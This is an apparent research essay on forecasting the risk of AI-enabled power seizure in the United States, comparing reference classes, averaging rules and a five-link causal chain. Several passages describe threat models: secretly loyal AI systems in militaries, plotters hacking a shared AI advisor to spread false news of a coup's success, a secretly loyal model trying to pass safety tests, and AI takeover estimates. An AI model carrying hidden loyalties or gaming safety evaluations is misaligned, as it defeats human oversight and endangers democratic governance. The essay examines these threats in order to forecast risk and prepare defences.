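*The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes an index that combines 153 questions about American democracy, such as whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot. The index's expected level for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then fell to 39%. Both numbers average the chances of many separate and often lesser events, so neither is the chance that democracy will end.

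The expert survey is more useful for judging the effect of AI. If each of the eight democracies had the same independent chance of becoming authoritarian by 2040, that chance would have to be about 12% to produce a 25% chance of two or more doing so. It would also imply a 6% chance of three or more, close to the experts' 5%. At a constant hazard, 12% by 2040 becomes about 24% over 30 years. If 46% of these breakdowns lasted, as in the record of elected leaders, the chance of a lasting breakdown would be 11%. If only a third of those left the ruler unchecked, the chance of that outcome would be 4%. These figures are averages for eight countries in a world of rapid AI progress, so the figures for the United States could be quite different.

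### Stable democracies or presidential ones

In October 2020, a user of the forum LessWrong asked what the prior probability of a coup in the United States should be, given that the country is an old, rich, presidential democracy. Tim Liptrot replied that very few presidential systems are that old. Long-lived democracies such as Sweden and New Zealand work differently, and the democracies most like the United States had coups long ago. He put the base rate at about 0.3% if that problem is ignored, and at about 3% for presidential democracies.

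Liptrot did not give a period for either figure. Over 30 years, they amount to 9% and 60% if they are annual rates, or 2% and 20% if they apply to a four-year presidential term. If they already cover 30 years, the 3% stays at 3%. The missing period could therefore change that figure twentyfold, while the choice between the classes changes the estimate tenfold.

To test the classes fairly, both sides would have had to commit to definitions and predictions before looking at the results. Someone who preferred stable democracies would have had to say how old or rich a country must be, whether France in 1958 counts as a coup, and what would remove the United States from the class. In a related LessWrong discussion, one person claimed that no rich, old democracy had ever had a coup, then accepted France as an exception when someone else raised it. Someone who preferred presidential democracies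 would have had to define them and predict that they fail more often than parliamentary democracies of the same age and income.

Treisman's models, from the following year, come close to testing that prediction. In four of his five main models, the risk of breakdown is 21% to 31% higher under presidential systems after adjusting for income, length of democratic experience and several other factors. None of these differences was statistically significant. With the Polity data, the margin of error runs from a one-third reduction in risk to slightly more than a doubling. The tenfold gap in Liptrot's figures therefore probably arises mostly because presidential democracies tend to be poorer and younger. A forecaster who started from 0.3% could raise the estimate to about 0.4% for a presidential system.

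Even this adjustment accounts for only one of the country's unusual features. Liptrot thought federalism made a coup less likely, because the states could resist one and factions that already control a state have less to gain from seizing the capital. Someone could therefore argue for using federal democracies as the reference class instead of presidential ones.

A forecaster known as Semiotic Rivalry avoided this kind of exchange by naming conditions for a higher estimate. In a comment quoted under *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*, the forecaster would not go above 5% for an authoritarian takeover unless the government openly disobeyed the Supreme Court or, at the very least, the Senate filibuster ended. Others can dispute these conditions, but they can also check whether they have been met.

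### Which disagreements remain

Putting two estimates in the same unit can reveal agreement. Liptrot thought Chile's risk of a coup in the early 1970s was perhaps 25% over five years, or 5.6% a year. The statistical model described by Good Authority put Chile's risk of democratic breakdown in 1972 at just under 7% a year, 203 times the American risk in 2016. The two estimates are therefore close for Chile, which was near failure. For the United States, which has never failed, the model's estimate was below 0.03% a year, about a tenth of Liptrot's 0.3% if that figure is also annual.

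Davidson's 10% is also compatible with the lower historical estimates. His 2% for a world without AI lies between the 1% based on coups in rich democracies and the 3% based on elected leaders. The remaining 8 percentage points are for risk from AI, which the historical classes leave out. The prediction platforms' questions cover milder events, which explains most of their apparent conflict with his estimate.

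Even when estimates answer the standard question, they can differ sixtyfold depending on whether someone still groups the United States with old, rich democracies. Someone who relies on its wealth and long democratic history can get an estimate below 0.2%, while someone who thinks its democratic breakdown may already have begun can get 12%.

The effect of AI is even harder to settle. Lowering both of Davidson's 40% steps to 20% reduces their product from 16% to 4%, and raising both to 60% increases it to 36%.

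## Combine the classes by weighting them

A forecaster who needs one number for the United States could use a rule to select a single class or average the estimates from different classes. The selection rules provide good reasons to prefer rich democracies to all states, but they can't determine whether a rich democracy in decline still belongs with the stable ones. The estimate is 0.2% if it does and 12% if it doesn't, and averaging the two gives anything from 0.5% to 9.6%, depending on the weights and the formula.

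### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

For a coup in the United States, Reichenbach's narrowest class with reliable statistics might be the country's own history, which contains no successful coup in 218 years of democracy. But Reichenbach did not say how many years of data are enough to make the statistics reliable.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg dealt with this by giving each class an interval instead of a single frequency. His theory rests on the idea that probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world and that the probability of a specific event should depend on everything we know about it (Kyburg and Teng, 2009, *Evidential Probability*). If one class's interval lies inside another's, the two records don't conflict, and the forecaster can use the tighter interval even when it comes from the broader class. American history alone is compatible with any 30-year coup risk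 from zero to 34%. The record of rich democracies narrows this to between zero and 4.8%, so the forecaster should use rich democracies. The interval for all states, about 42% to 50%, conflicts with the one for rich democracies, so the forecaster should still use rich democracies because they are the more specific class.

Combining classes is harder when a country belongs to two that overlap and neither contains the other. The United States is a Western democracy, and Laplace's rule gives such countries a 4% chance of breakdown within 30 years. It is also a democracy in an episode of decline, and 77% of those break down. Only one episode in a Western democracy has ended since 1994, so there are almost no statistics for the overlap. Reichenbach thought that no formal rule could help here and that the only remedy was to collect more data on the overlap.

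Thorn disagrees in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, which compares three rules for combining two frequencies. Kyburg and Teng's rule gives the smallest interval that covers both, which here is 4% to 77%. After the later steps of the calculation for elected leaders, this becomes 0.6% to 12%, so the rule does not narrow the gap between the two estimates.

Thorn's own rule gives a single number. Imagine pairing every Western democracy with every declining one, then keeping only the pairs in which both broke down or both survived. The United States paired with itself must be one of these. The share of the remaining pairs that broke down is

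r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

This amounts to multiplying the odds, which gives 12% for classes at 4% and 77%. But the rule treats 50% as neutral, so any lower frequency counts as evidence against the event. Two classes with a frequency of 1% each would give 0.01%, even if 1% were the average for all countries.

The philosopher John Pollock's rule corrects for the overall frequency. Thorn objects that Pollock measures this frequency among all objects in the universe, which can produce absurd results. The objection is much weaker if the forecaster instead uses the rate for all democracies, a 47% chance of breakdown within 30 years. Pollock's rule then gives 14%, close to Thorn's 12%. Either figure gives an answer of about 2% to the standard question. But using either rule in effect means assuming that being Western and being in decline are independent pieces of evidence, which is exactly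 what people disagree about.

### Choosing a class by model selection

Courts face similar disputes. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) gives the example of a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers want to measure her background risk among women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes, which implies a higher background risk.

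Cheng's proposal is to treat each class as a statistical model. A model with too few variables misses real differences between cases, while one with too many fits random noise and predicts new cases badly. An overly narrow class makes the second mistake. Statisticians have criteria that balance fit against complexity, and a court could use one to compare the two sides' classes. A common choice is the Akaike information criterion,

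AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of rates the model estimates and L is the probability it gives to the observed data. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the 1,850 country-years from rich democracies, which had no successful coups, are among the 12,000 country-years in the coup data, which had 245. A model with a single rate for all states scores 2,394. Giving rich democracies their own rate lowers the score to 2,313, a large improvement. Giving the United States its own rate as well raises the score to 2,315, because the extra rate doesn't improve the fit. Even if clustering left the data with only a tenth as much information, the model with a separate rate for rich democracies alone would still score best.

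The same method works badly for the dispute about decline. No Western democracy has broken down since 1994, so giving the declining ones their own rate cannot improve the fit. Using the criterion would put the United States back with the stable democracies, but only because the record is too short to show a difference. The criterion also compares models of the same data, so it can't be used to choose between a list of coups and a list of technological monopolies.

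Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, thinks Cheng's approach is workable but prefers a simpler one. The forecaster identifies the features that correlate with the outcome and uses the class of cases that share all of them. In the case both discuss, a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled through Kennedy Airport on seven earlier trips. Being a Nigerian drug courier was relevant to the amount, but his day job as a toll collector was not. When too few cases share all the relevant features, Franklin considers the problem unsolved. If 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, any estimate of the chance that a Texan philosopher is a millionaire is unreliable, even if it happens to be correct.

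### Averaging the estimates

The simplest average is the arithmetic mean, in which each estimate pᵢ has a weight wᵢ and the weights add up to one:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

This formula is right if exactly one class is correct and each weight is the chance that its class is the correct one. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. To compute it, the forecaster converts each probability into odds, p/(1 − p), raises the odds to the power of their weight, multiplies the results and converts the product back into a probability.

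With equal weights on estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%, the arithmetic mean is 12.8% and the geometric mean of odds is 2.9%. The 40% estimate contributes 10 of the 12.8 percentage points in the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is more sensitive to low estimates. Replacing 0.1% with 0.001% leaves the arithmetic mean at 12.8% but reduces the geometric mean to 0.9%.

The table repeats the calculation with the central estimates from coups in all states (6%), coups in rich democracies (1%), elected leaders (3%), bids for hegemony and conquests (7%), and technological monopolies (0.8%).

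| Estimates | Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 40% | Equal | 12.8% | 2.9% |
| The same four | 10% on the highest, 30% on each of the others | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| The five central estimates | Equal | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| The same five | Half on coups in all states | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| The same five | Half on coups in rich democracies | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.2% and 12% | Equal | 6.1% | 1.6% |
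| The same two | 80% on 0.2% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| The same two | 80% on 12% | 9.6% | 5.5% |

The choice of formula matters little when combining the five central estimates, because they are close together. When combining 0.2% and 12%, it matters about as much as the choice of weights.

Averaging all five estimates is also a mistake, because the risks from coups and from elected leaders should be added together. The average of 1% for coups and 3% for elected leaders is 2%, which is less than the risk from elected leaders alone. It makes more sense to average only the two coup estimates, 6% and 1%, which gives 3.5% with the arithmetic mean or about 2.5% with the geometric mean. Adding 3% for elected leaders to either average gives about 6%. A forecaster who uses only rich democracies for the coup estimate gets about 4%.

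### Using the record to set the weights

Bayesian model averaging makes the weights depend partly on evidence. The forecaster starts with a weight for each class, multiplies it by the probability of what happened afterwards, given that class's rate, and rescales the weights to add up to one. For example, the United States had a 22% chance of avoiding a successful coup from 1950 to 2023 at the all-states rate of 2% a year, and a 96% chance at the rich-democracy rate of 0.05%. Equal starting weights therefore become 19% for all states and 81% for rich democracies.

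This works because the two rates are far apart. If one class implies a 30-year risk of 1% and another implies 7%, the same 74 years shift equal starting weights only to 54% for the first class and 46% for the second. When the risks are this low, the final weights will stay close to the ones the forecaster started with.

A hierarchical model treats each country's rate as one draw from a wider distribution, and pulls estimates based on little data towards the overall rate. In a simple version, a country with s events in N years has an estimated annual rate of

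(s + rK)/(N + K),

where r is the overall rate and K is the number of years of evidence the overall rate is worth. If countries differ widely, K should be small. For the United States, with no successful coups in 218 years, setting K at 50 and r at 2% gives a 30-year risk of 11%. Pulling the estimate towards the rich-democracy rate of 0.05% instead gives 0.3%. The method says how far to move an estimate, but the forecaster still has to choose which group of countries to move it towards.

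### Freitas-Groff's estimates for AI takeover

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to combine classes for a related question, whether AI systems will take power for themselves, which the standard question excludes. It estimates the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that it would control. It gives both estimates over ten years, over fifty years and per event. The table shows the fifty-year figures for extinction.

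| Class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New species much more intelligent or capable than existing ones | 0% | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | Almost 0% | 59% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems to date | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
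| All classes | – | – | 3.75% | 0.03% |

For resources, Freitas-Groff also looked at how much governments and companies control, on the theory that an organisation is more intelligent than any of its members.

Each class required further choices about what to count. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans reached them. Counting only humans therefore gives an extinction rate of 50%. No other great ape is known to have caused an extinction, so averaging over the eight living species of great ape gives 6%. Averaging over about 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. Freitas-Groff included all three rates.

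He started from equal weights, reduced them for estimates that largely duplicated each other, and sometimes adjusted them by intuition. Intelligent species got the most weight overall, followed by other extinction threats. Because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, he replaced each zero with the next most extreme estimate in its class. No invention has caused human extinction, so for inventions he used the Jeffreys prior, under which ten inventions that didn't cause extinction would imply a 4.5% chance that the next one will. He thought such figures should perhaps serve as an upper bound, since they ignore everything else we know.

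Different ways of combining and interpreting the classes gave chances of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For the same classes, the overall mean was about 4% with one averaging formula and 0.03% with the other, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

Some of the averages also look wrong. The geometric mean for AI systems to date is higher than the highest estimate in that class. For the share of resources AI would control, the overall geometric mean rises from 0.8% over ten years to 26% over fifty, but no single class rises more than about elevenfold, so either the weights changed or the spreadsheet contains an error. Freitas-Groff called the exercise rough, and its results are better evidence of how much the method matters than of how large the risk is.

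### Davidson's weights for AI timelines

Davidson used reference classes to forecast when somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) four years before he estimated the risk of an AI-enabled coup. He defined AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), he began with Laplace's rule, which implied a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He thought this was too high because the rule gives the first year of research a 50% chance of success.

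He let the starting chance be 1/N instead. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

1/(N + n/v),

where v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures change the estimate. When v is 1, this is the formula for pulling an estimate towards an overall rate, with r equal to 1/N and K equal to N. The same correction lowers the 13% chance that Laplace's rule gave the United States of losing its democracy within 30 years. Starting from 1 in 300 would give 5.6%.

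Davidson chose N by looking at four reference classes. He considered the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, although it supported starting chances from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50. Notable mathematical conjectures had the best data, with about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, but he considered them the least informative because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. He did not find a precise formula useful for combining the classes, so he used judgement to settle on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best single estimate.

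He did use explicit weights for a later choice, whether to measure progress in calendar years, researcher-years or computing power. His central case gave each measure a weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He said he set these weights by intuition. He then updated them on the failure to build AGI so far. For example, if one measure had implied a 50% chance of that failure and another 25%, equal weights on the two would become two-thirds and one-third. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

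### Whether weighting ends the dispute

If forecasters choose the weights by intuition, two people who disagree about the classes can disagree about the weights instead. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo similarly argued that statistical models of evidence in court do not achieve much if choosing a class comes down to subjective judgement. Cheng set out to answer that objection.

Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because a forecaster still has to decide what counts as one class. They could replace rich democracies with four overlapping classes, such as rich, old, Western and federal democracies. If each gave 1%, the equal-weighted average of the central estimates would fall from 3.6% to 2.6%, the same as if rich democracies had been given half the weight. Reducing the weight of near-duplicates, as Freitas-Groff did, prevents the worst abuses but also requires judgement.

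Freitas-Groff found the complaint about reference class tennis "informative but not all that damning". Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of results suggests a reasonable range. The exercise also shows which classes someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his case, the more weight people put on what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

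His last point seems the strongest. All five central estimates for power seizure are 7% or lower, so someone who believes the risk is 30% probably has to rely on an argument about how AI changes things, which critics can examine directly. The spread of the estimates is less informative, because nobody drew these classes at random from all the possible ones and the true probability could easily lie outside their range.

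### Many predictions and a single one

Statistical methods can do more when someone has to make thousands of predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, by Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert, considers a hospital with two models that predict which patients will need to return. The models are equally accurate overall but disagree about many patients. The hospital can sort these patients into two groups, those for whom the first model predicts a higher risk than the second and those for whom it predicts a lower risk. At least one group must be fairly large. The models' average predictions for that group differ, so at least one model must be wrong about how many of those patients return.

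The hospital can then correct that model and repeat the process. Each correction reduces the error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. By then the two models give nearly the same estimates for nearly everyone. In one example, fewer than 34,000 records are enough for the models to agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases.

Coup forecasters have about 12,000 country-years, which are not independent. A tolerance of 5 percentage points would also be useless to them, since annual risks of 0.1% and 2% would count as the same. By the same formula, guaranteeing agreement to within half a percentage point would take tens of millions of country-years. Forecasters could still use a cruder version of the test. For example, if one model predicts more coups than another in a large group of countries, they can count the coups that follow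 and see which prediction was closer.

The method can't determine the probability for one member of the group. Roth and Tolbert discuss a rodeo at which 990 of 1,000 spectators did not pay, but nine of the ten boy scouts and two of the three Canadians paid. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout, so the chance that he did not pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the class. More rodeos might include other Canadian boy scouts, but forecasters of AI-enabled power seizure have no completed case yet to compare their predictions with.

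## Choose classes by shared causal mechanism

In mechanism matching, the forecaster prefers reference classes in which the causes at work are those expected in the new case. For example, someone who knew why most of the boy scouts at the rodeo had paid could make a better guess about whether Alfred had. If a scoutmaster had bought tickets for the whole troop, it would not matter that Alfred was Canadian. For AI-enabled power seizure, mechanism matching gives a good reason to discount some of the record, because past coups depended on soldiers whom AI might replace. But it does not narrow the estimate much, since a chain of five steps built this way gives anything from 0.04% to 18%.

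### When a comparison supports a conclusion

Counting similarities is a poor way to choose a reference class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* illustrates this with the search for life on Mars. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might also exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder to sustain, so this extra similarity weakens the case for life on Mars today.

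The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two conditions for a good analogy. The known case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference between the two. The record of rich democracies may fail the second condition if wealth and stability prevent coups through human soldiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many analogies show only that an idea is worth taking seriously, without supporting any particular probability. The analogy with the conquistadors is probably of this kind.

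Showing that two cases share a mechanism is hard without already knowing the answer. A researcher who fully understood the mechanism in the new case would not need the old one, a problem known as the extrapolator's circle. To avoid this, the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed comparing only the stages where the mechanisms are likely to differ, ideally a late stage that every effect must pass through (discussed in Khosrowi 2019, *Extrapolation of causal effects*). For example, toxicologists knew that aflatoxin, a poison from mould, caused liver cancer in some animals. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. On Steel's account, toxicologists could settle whether aflatoxin causes liver cancer in people by checking a late stage of how the human body processes the poison, without tracing every earlier one.

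In a power seizure, the corresponding stage is when those with enough force to stop it either step in or don't. This matters whether the attempt comes from a general, a president or someone who has hacked a robot army.

Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method works well for predictions. In Steel's aflatoxin example, people had already been exposed, so there was human evidence to examine. But if nobody has ever handed out bed nets in a region, its malaria statistics can't show whether people there will sleep under them or use them for fishing. Similarly, there are no statistics on how an AI-run army responds to an unlawful order.

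Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the mechanism separately and using qualitative evidence. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a net. Forecasters could likewise test in simulations whether AI models obey unlawful orders, and read the contracts under which armies buy them. But residents may give misleading answers, and Forethought warns that a secretly loyal AI system might try hard to pass safety tests.

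The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a result from one population applies to another. Suppose a treatment helps 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones in Los Angeles, where 30% of patients are older. It then helps 16% overall. If half of New York's patients are older, the expected figure there is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

This calculation assumes that the treatment works equally well at each age in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim then replaced age with language skill, which is related to age but doesn't affect how people respond to treatment. The Los Angeles result needs adjusting if the difference in skill reflects a difference in age, but not if New Yorkers simply learn languages earlier. The statistics on skill look the same either way, so the researcher has to know what caused the difference.

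National income may be a similar stand-in. If rich democracies avoid coups because of habits their armies developed over generations, a country that replaced its army with robots would lose that protection even if its income stayed high. A forecaster can't adjust the historical rate for this change, as one can for age, because no state has existed where a seizure didn't need human soldiers. There is therefore no coup rate for such states to use in the adjustment.

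Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams marking each mechanism that might differ between two settings. If every mechanism might differ, nothing learned in one setting applies to the other. For AI-enabled power seizure, the ambition of generals and presidents probably carries over from the past, but the obedience of soldiers may not.

### Coups as coordination games

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) uses data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain how coups succeed. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing, and is not much like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), he said that soldiers choosing a side mainly want to avoid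 a civil war, so they join whichever side they expect to win, even if they dislike it.

Suppose an army has ten battalions, and each commander will join a coup only if at least five others seem to have joined. Nobody joining and everybody joining are then both stable outcomes. A plotter with two battalions doesn't have to defeat the other eight if he can convince their commanders that three more have already joined him.

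This explains why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have won. Davidson described another tactic on AXRP, in which plotters call the senior officers to a meeting, tell them that everyone has agreed to the coup, and rely on nobody objecting. Singh found that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, and thought this was because generals can more easily make success look certain. A coup's opponents can use the same logic to defeat it. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh credits the failure of Spain's 1981 coup to the king's television broadcast, which he made in military uniform with all his medals.

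Some reviewers think Singh leaves out too much. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review that shares the book's title, points out that generals also command more soldiers and weapons, so their higher success rate is also consistent with the idea of a coup as a battle. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. He also thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In Tokyo in 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards a revolt until the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered them to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

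These cases show that Singh's theory is incomplete, but they don't refute its main idea. Both the emperor's order and the Turkish crowds changed which side soldiers expected to win.

### How the need for cooperation protects democracies

If Singh is right, a democracy is safe from a military coup as long as soldiers expect one another to defend it. Plotters have to change the expectations of thousands of people, any of whom might report them. They also need civilians to keep the country running afterwards. Davidson mentioned that a military government in Ghana returned power to civilians because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs many willing people, which limits how extreme the project can be.

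Forethought thinks loyal AI could remove this limit after a coup as well as during one. AI workers could make strikes ineffective, and the new ruler could replace the people who helped with the coup. A government that taxed AI companies instead of citizens would have less reason to keep them prosperous, as has happened with citizens in some resource-rich countries.

AI could also help plotters exploit the coordination problem without replacing anyone. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers take advice from the same AI system. The plotters hack it and use it to tell all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

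Davidson thinks a plotter could seize power with only 10% of the military's AI systems secretly loyal to them, if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Robots that refused every illegal order might therefore still fail to protect the government.

Forethought acknowledges most of the reasons to doubt that all this would happen. Rival AI projects could restrain a company executive, but would do less to stop a president who commands robots from every supplier.

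Armies are also cautious about autonomous weapons and will face pressure to make the weapons obey the law. Forethought expects military competition to overcome much of this caution, but automation could still take longer than the 30 years in the standard question. Building a secret loyalty into a major AI model would currently take a lot of technical work that others would probably notice. Hacking many different military systems at once also sounds implausible, although it would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of them with the same flaws.

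Defenders could also use AI to look for hidden loyalties, fix security flaws and quickly tell soldiers that a coup has little support. How much this would help depends on whether the defenders' AI is as good as the plotters' and whether auditors can see how a model was trained.

AI could make democracies safer than they are now. If human soldiers mostly join the side they expect to win, they protect a government only while it seems likely to survive. Machines that reliably defended the constitution, regardless of who seemed to be winning, would be a stronger safeguard. Military automation could therefore raise or lower the risk of a power seizure, depending on how governments design the systems.

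### Breaking a seizure into links

The causes may change at some stages but not others, so a forecaster can split the standard question into five links and look for evidence about each separately. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the links' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier links having happened. The low and high values below are judgements, informed by the historical record where it helps.

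| Link | Useful evidence | Poor evidence | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gains concentrated capability | Technological monopolies and AI leads | Coups, whose plotters used existing armies | 20% | 70% |
| They choose to act | Coup attempts and elected leaders who attacked checks on their power | Commercial monopolies, whose owners had no means of seizing a state | 10% | 50% |
| Nobody detects and stops them in time | Conspiracies that governments uncovered | Elected leaders, who often act openly and legally | 30% | 80% |
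| They overcome armed and civil resistance | Success rates of coups | Bids for hegemony, which other states resisted | 20% | 70% |
| They keep unchecked control for ten years | How long dictators and electoral autocracies last | Conquistadors, whose kings could replace them | 30% | 90% |
| Whole chain | | | 0.04% | 18% |

The durations of past leads help estimate the chance that one group gets much better AI than everyone else, but not the chance that a president gets a personally loyal army.

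Coup attempts show that people with the means to seize power sometimes try, but past rates of attempts probably underestimate how likely someone with an AI advantage would be to try. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, finds that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether plotters make an attempt. A general who would never attempt a coup that depended on the loyalty of human soldiers might attempt one if he had robots.

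The best evidence on detection is the Cline Center's list of coup events, in which 76% reached open action and the rest were conspiracies. The true share is uncertain because records of foiled plots are unreliable. An AI-enabled plot might need far fewer people who could reveal it, but defenders could also use AI to search for it.

About half of coup attempts succeed. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that the rate has stayed near one-half, even as attempts have become much rarer, because plotters choose when to act. The rate may not apply to AI-enabled power seizures, because an executive who could secretly make an AI system loyal to them and wait for years might act only when success was almost certain.

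For lasting control, the low value of 30% is roughly the share of African coups that produced a ruler who held power for ten years. Those rulers depended on people who could turn against them. A ruler with loyal AI might not depend on such people, so the high value is 90%.

The extremes of the whole chain require every link to be low or every link to be high. If each link were equally likely to have either value, independently of the others, the average result would be

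45% × 30% × 55% × 45% × 60% = 2.0%.

But the links probably aren't independent. A very large AI lead would make a plot easier to hide, resistance easier to defeat and power easier to keep. If the links were equally likely to be all low or all high, the average would be 8.8%. The forecaster's view of how the links are related can therefore matter more than the value of any single link. The three middle links together give between 0.6% and 28%, so Davidson's 16% for two similar steps is towards the high end.

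### Three ways AI can change a base rate

AI can affect the historical estimate by making old kinds of seizure more common, removing a safeguard, or creating a new route to power. The examples below start from a 4% chance of a seizure over 30 years, the sum of 1% for coups in rich democracies and 3% for seizures by elected leaders.

If AI causes mass unemployment or international crises, it might multiply the risk of ordinary coups and democratic breakdowns. Doubling the annual hazard raises the 30-year chance from 4% to 7.8%.

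If AI removes a safeguard, the forecaster has to switch to a riskier class. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a government automates its army and civil service without replacing the protection that people provided. In that case the forecaster might use the 6% for coups in all states instead of 1%. For elected leaders, all lasting takeovers might become unchecked, instead of a third of them, which would raise that estimate from 3% to 9%. The overall result is

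0.7 × (1% + 3%) + 0.3 × (6% + 9%) = 7.3%.

This may still be too low, since even in the riskiest states of the past plotters had to win over soldiers.

If AI creates a new route to seizing power, the risk from that route adds to the risk from the old one. Adding the chain's 2% to the historical 4% gives 5.9%, after subtracting the small chance that both happen. Forethought describes fully autonomous armies as a "wholly new route" because nobody has been able to control a large military force without human soldiers before. A forecaster should not add the increases from all three calculations, because a president with a loyal robot army could appear in more than one of them.

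These differences affect how much the choice of reference class matters. To get from Davidson's 2% without AI to his 10% with it, AI would have to multiply the annual hazard by about five or add a new route with a risk of about 8%. In a country whose risk without AI is only 0.2%, the fivefold increase would raise the risk to 1%, while the new route would raise it to about 8%. Someone who thinks AI mainly multiplies old risks therefore needs to know whether the United States belongs with the safest democracies, while someone who thinks the main danger is a new route mostly needs to know about AI.

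### Testing the method

Matching classes by causal mechanism gives reasons for weights that would otherwise rest on intuition. The record of elected leaders deserves a lot of weight when the concern is a president who fills the government with loyal AI, because those leaders also replaced independent officials with loyal ones. Bids for hegemony deserve little weight, because the states in those systems had no common army or courts above them. The record of rich democracies deserves the most weight while soldiers are human, and less as armies automate. The conquistadors won largely by persuading other people to fight for them, so they are more relevant to a faction that uses AI to recruit supporters than to one with its own robot army.

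Choosing classes by mechanism also brings back the inside view, because forecasters must judge which mechanisms matter. The philosopher John Norton argues that formal rules for judging analogies always leave something to intuition. Singh and Orbach disagree about how much ideology and civilians matter in coups, even though they can study past coups and interview some of the participants. Forecasters have much less evidence about AI. A forecaster who thinks soldiers are the main protection against coups will move the United States to a riskier class when robots replace them, but one who gives more credit to courts, parties and voters will not.

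Choosing classes by causal mechanism could become another form of reference class tennis, with each side choosing the causes that suit its conclusion. But claims about causes are easier to investigate than claims about overall similarity. For example, researchers can study whether past coups failed because soldiers refused orders or because civilians resisted, and test how military AI systems handle illegal commands.

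A chain can also leave out routes to power. Hadshar expects extreme concentrations of power to depend on wealth and on the public's ability to understand events, as well as on deliberate power grabs. If change is very fast, or powerful people deliberately spread confusion, voters and courts may not realise that they are losing control until it is too late. This outcome might involve no secret plot to detect and no armed resistance to overcome, so the five-link chain would give it no probability. If three such routes each had a 1% chance, leaving them out would understate the risk by about 3 percentage points, more than the chain's own estimate of 2%.

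Adding more steps can make an estimate too low, even though it looks more careful. Five extra steps, each with an 80% chance of success, would cut the result by about two-thirds. Some of that reduction would count the same doubt twice, because a group that had hidden its plot and defeated the army would already have solved many of its smaller problems.

A forecaster can reduce both errors by using a short chain for each known route, adding the results, and including an allowance for unlisted routes. The obvious way to set that allowance is to check how often past seizures took a form experts had not expected, but this requires another reference class.

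## Check the choice against forecasting records

Nobody can score an estimate of AI-enabled power seizure yet, but forecasters can check whether base rates have worked elsewhere and which kinds of reference class predicted best. Base rates have a good record of predicting construction costs and the outcomes of political questions that resolve within about a year. Coup models rank countries by risk fairly well, but they are much less reliable at estimating the level of risk in any one country, which is what the standard question is about.

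### Large construction projects

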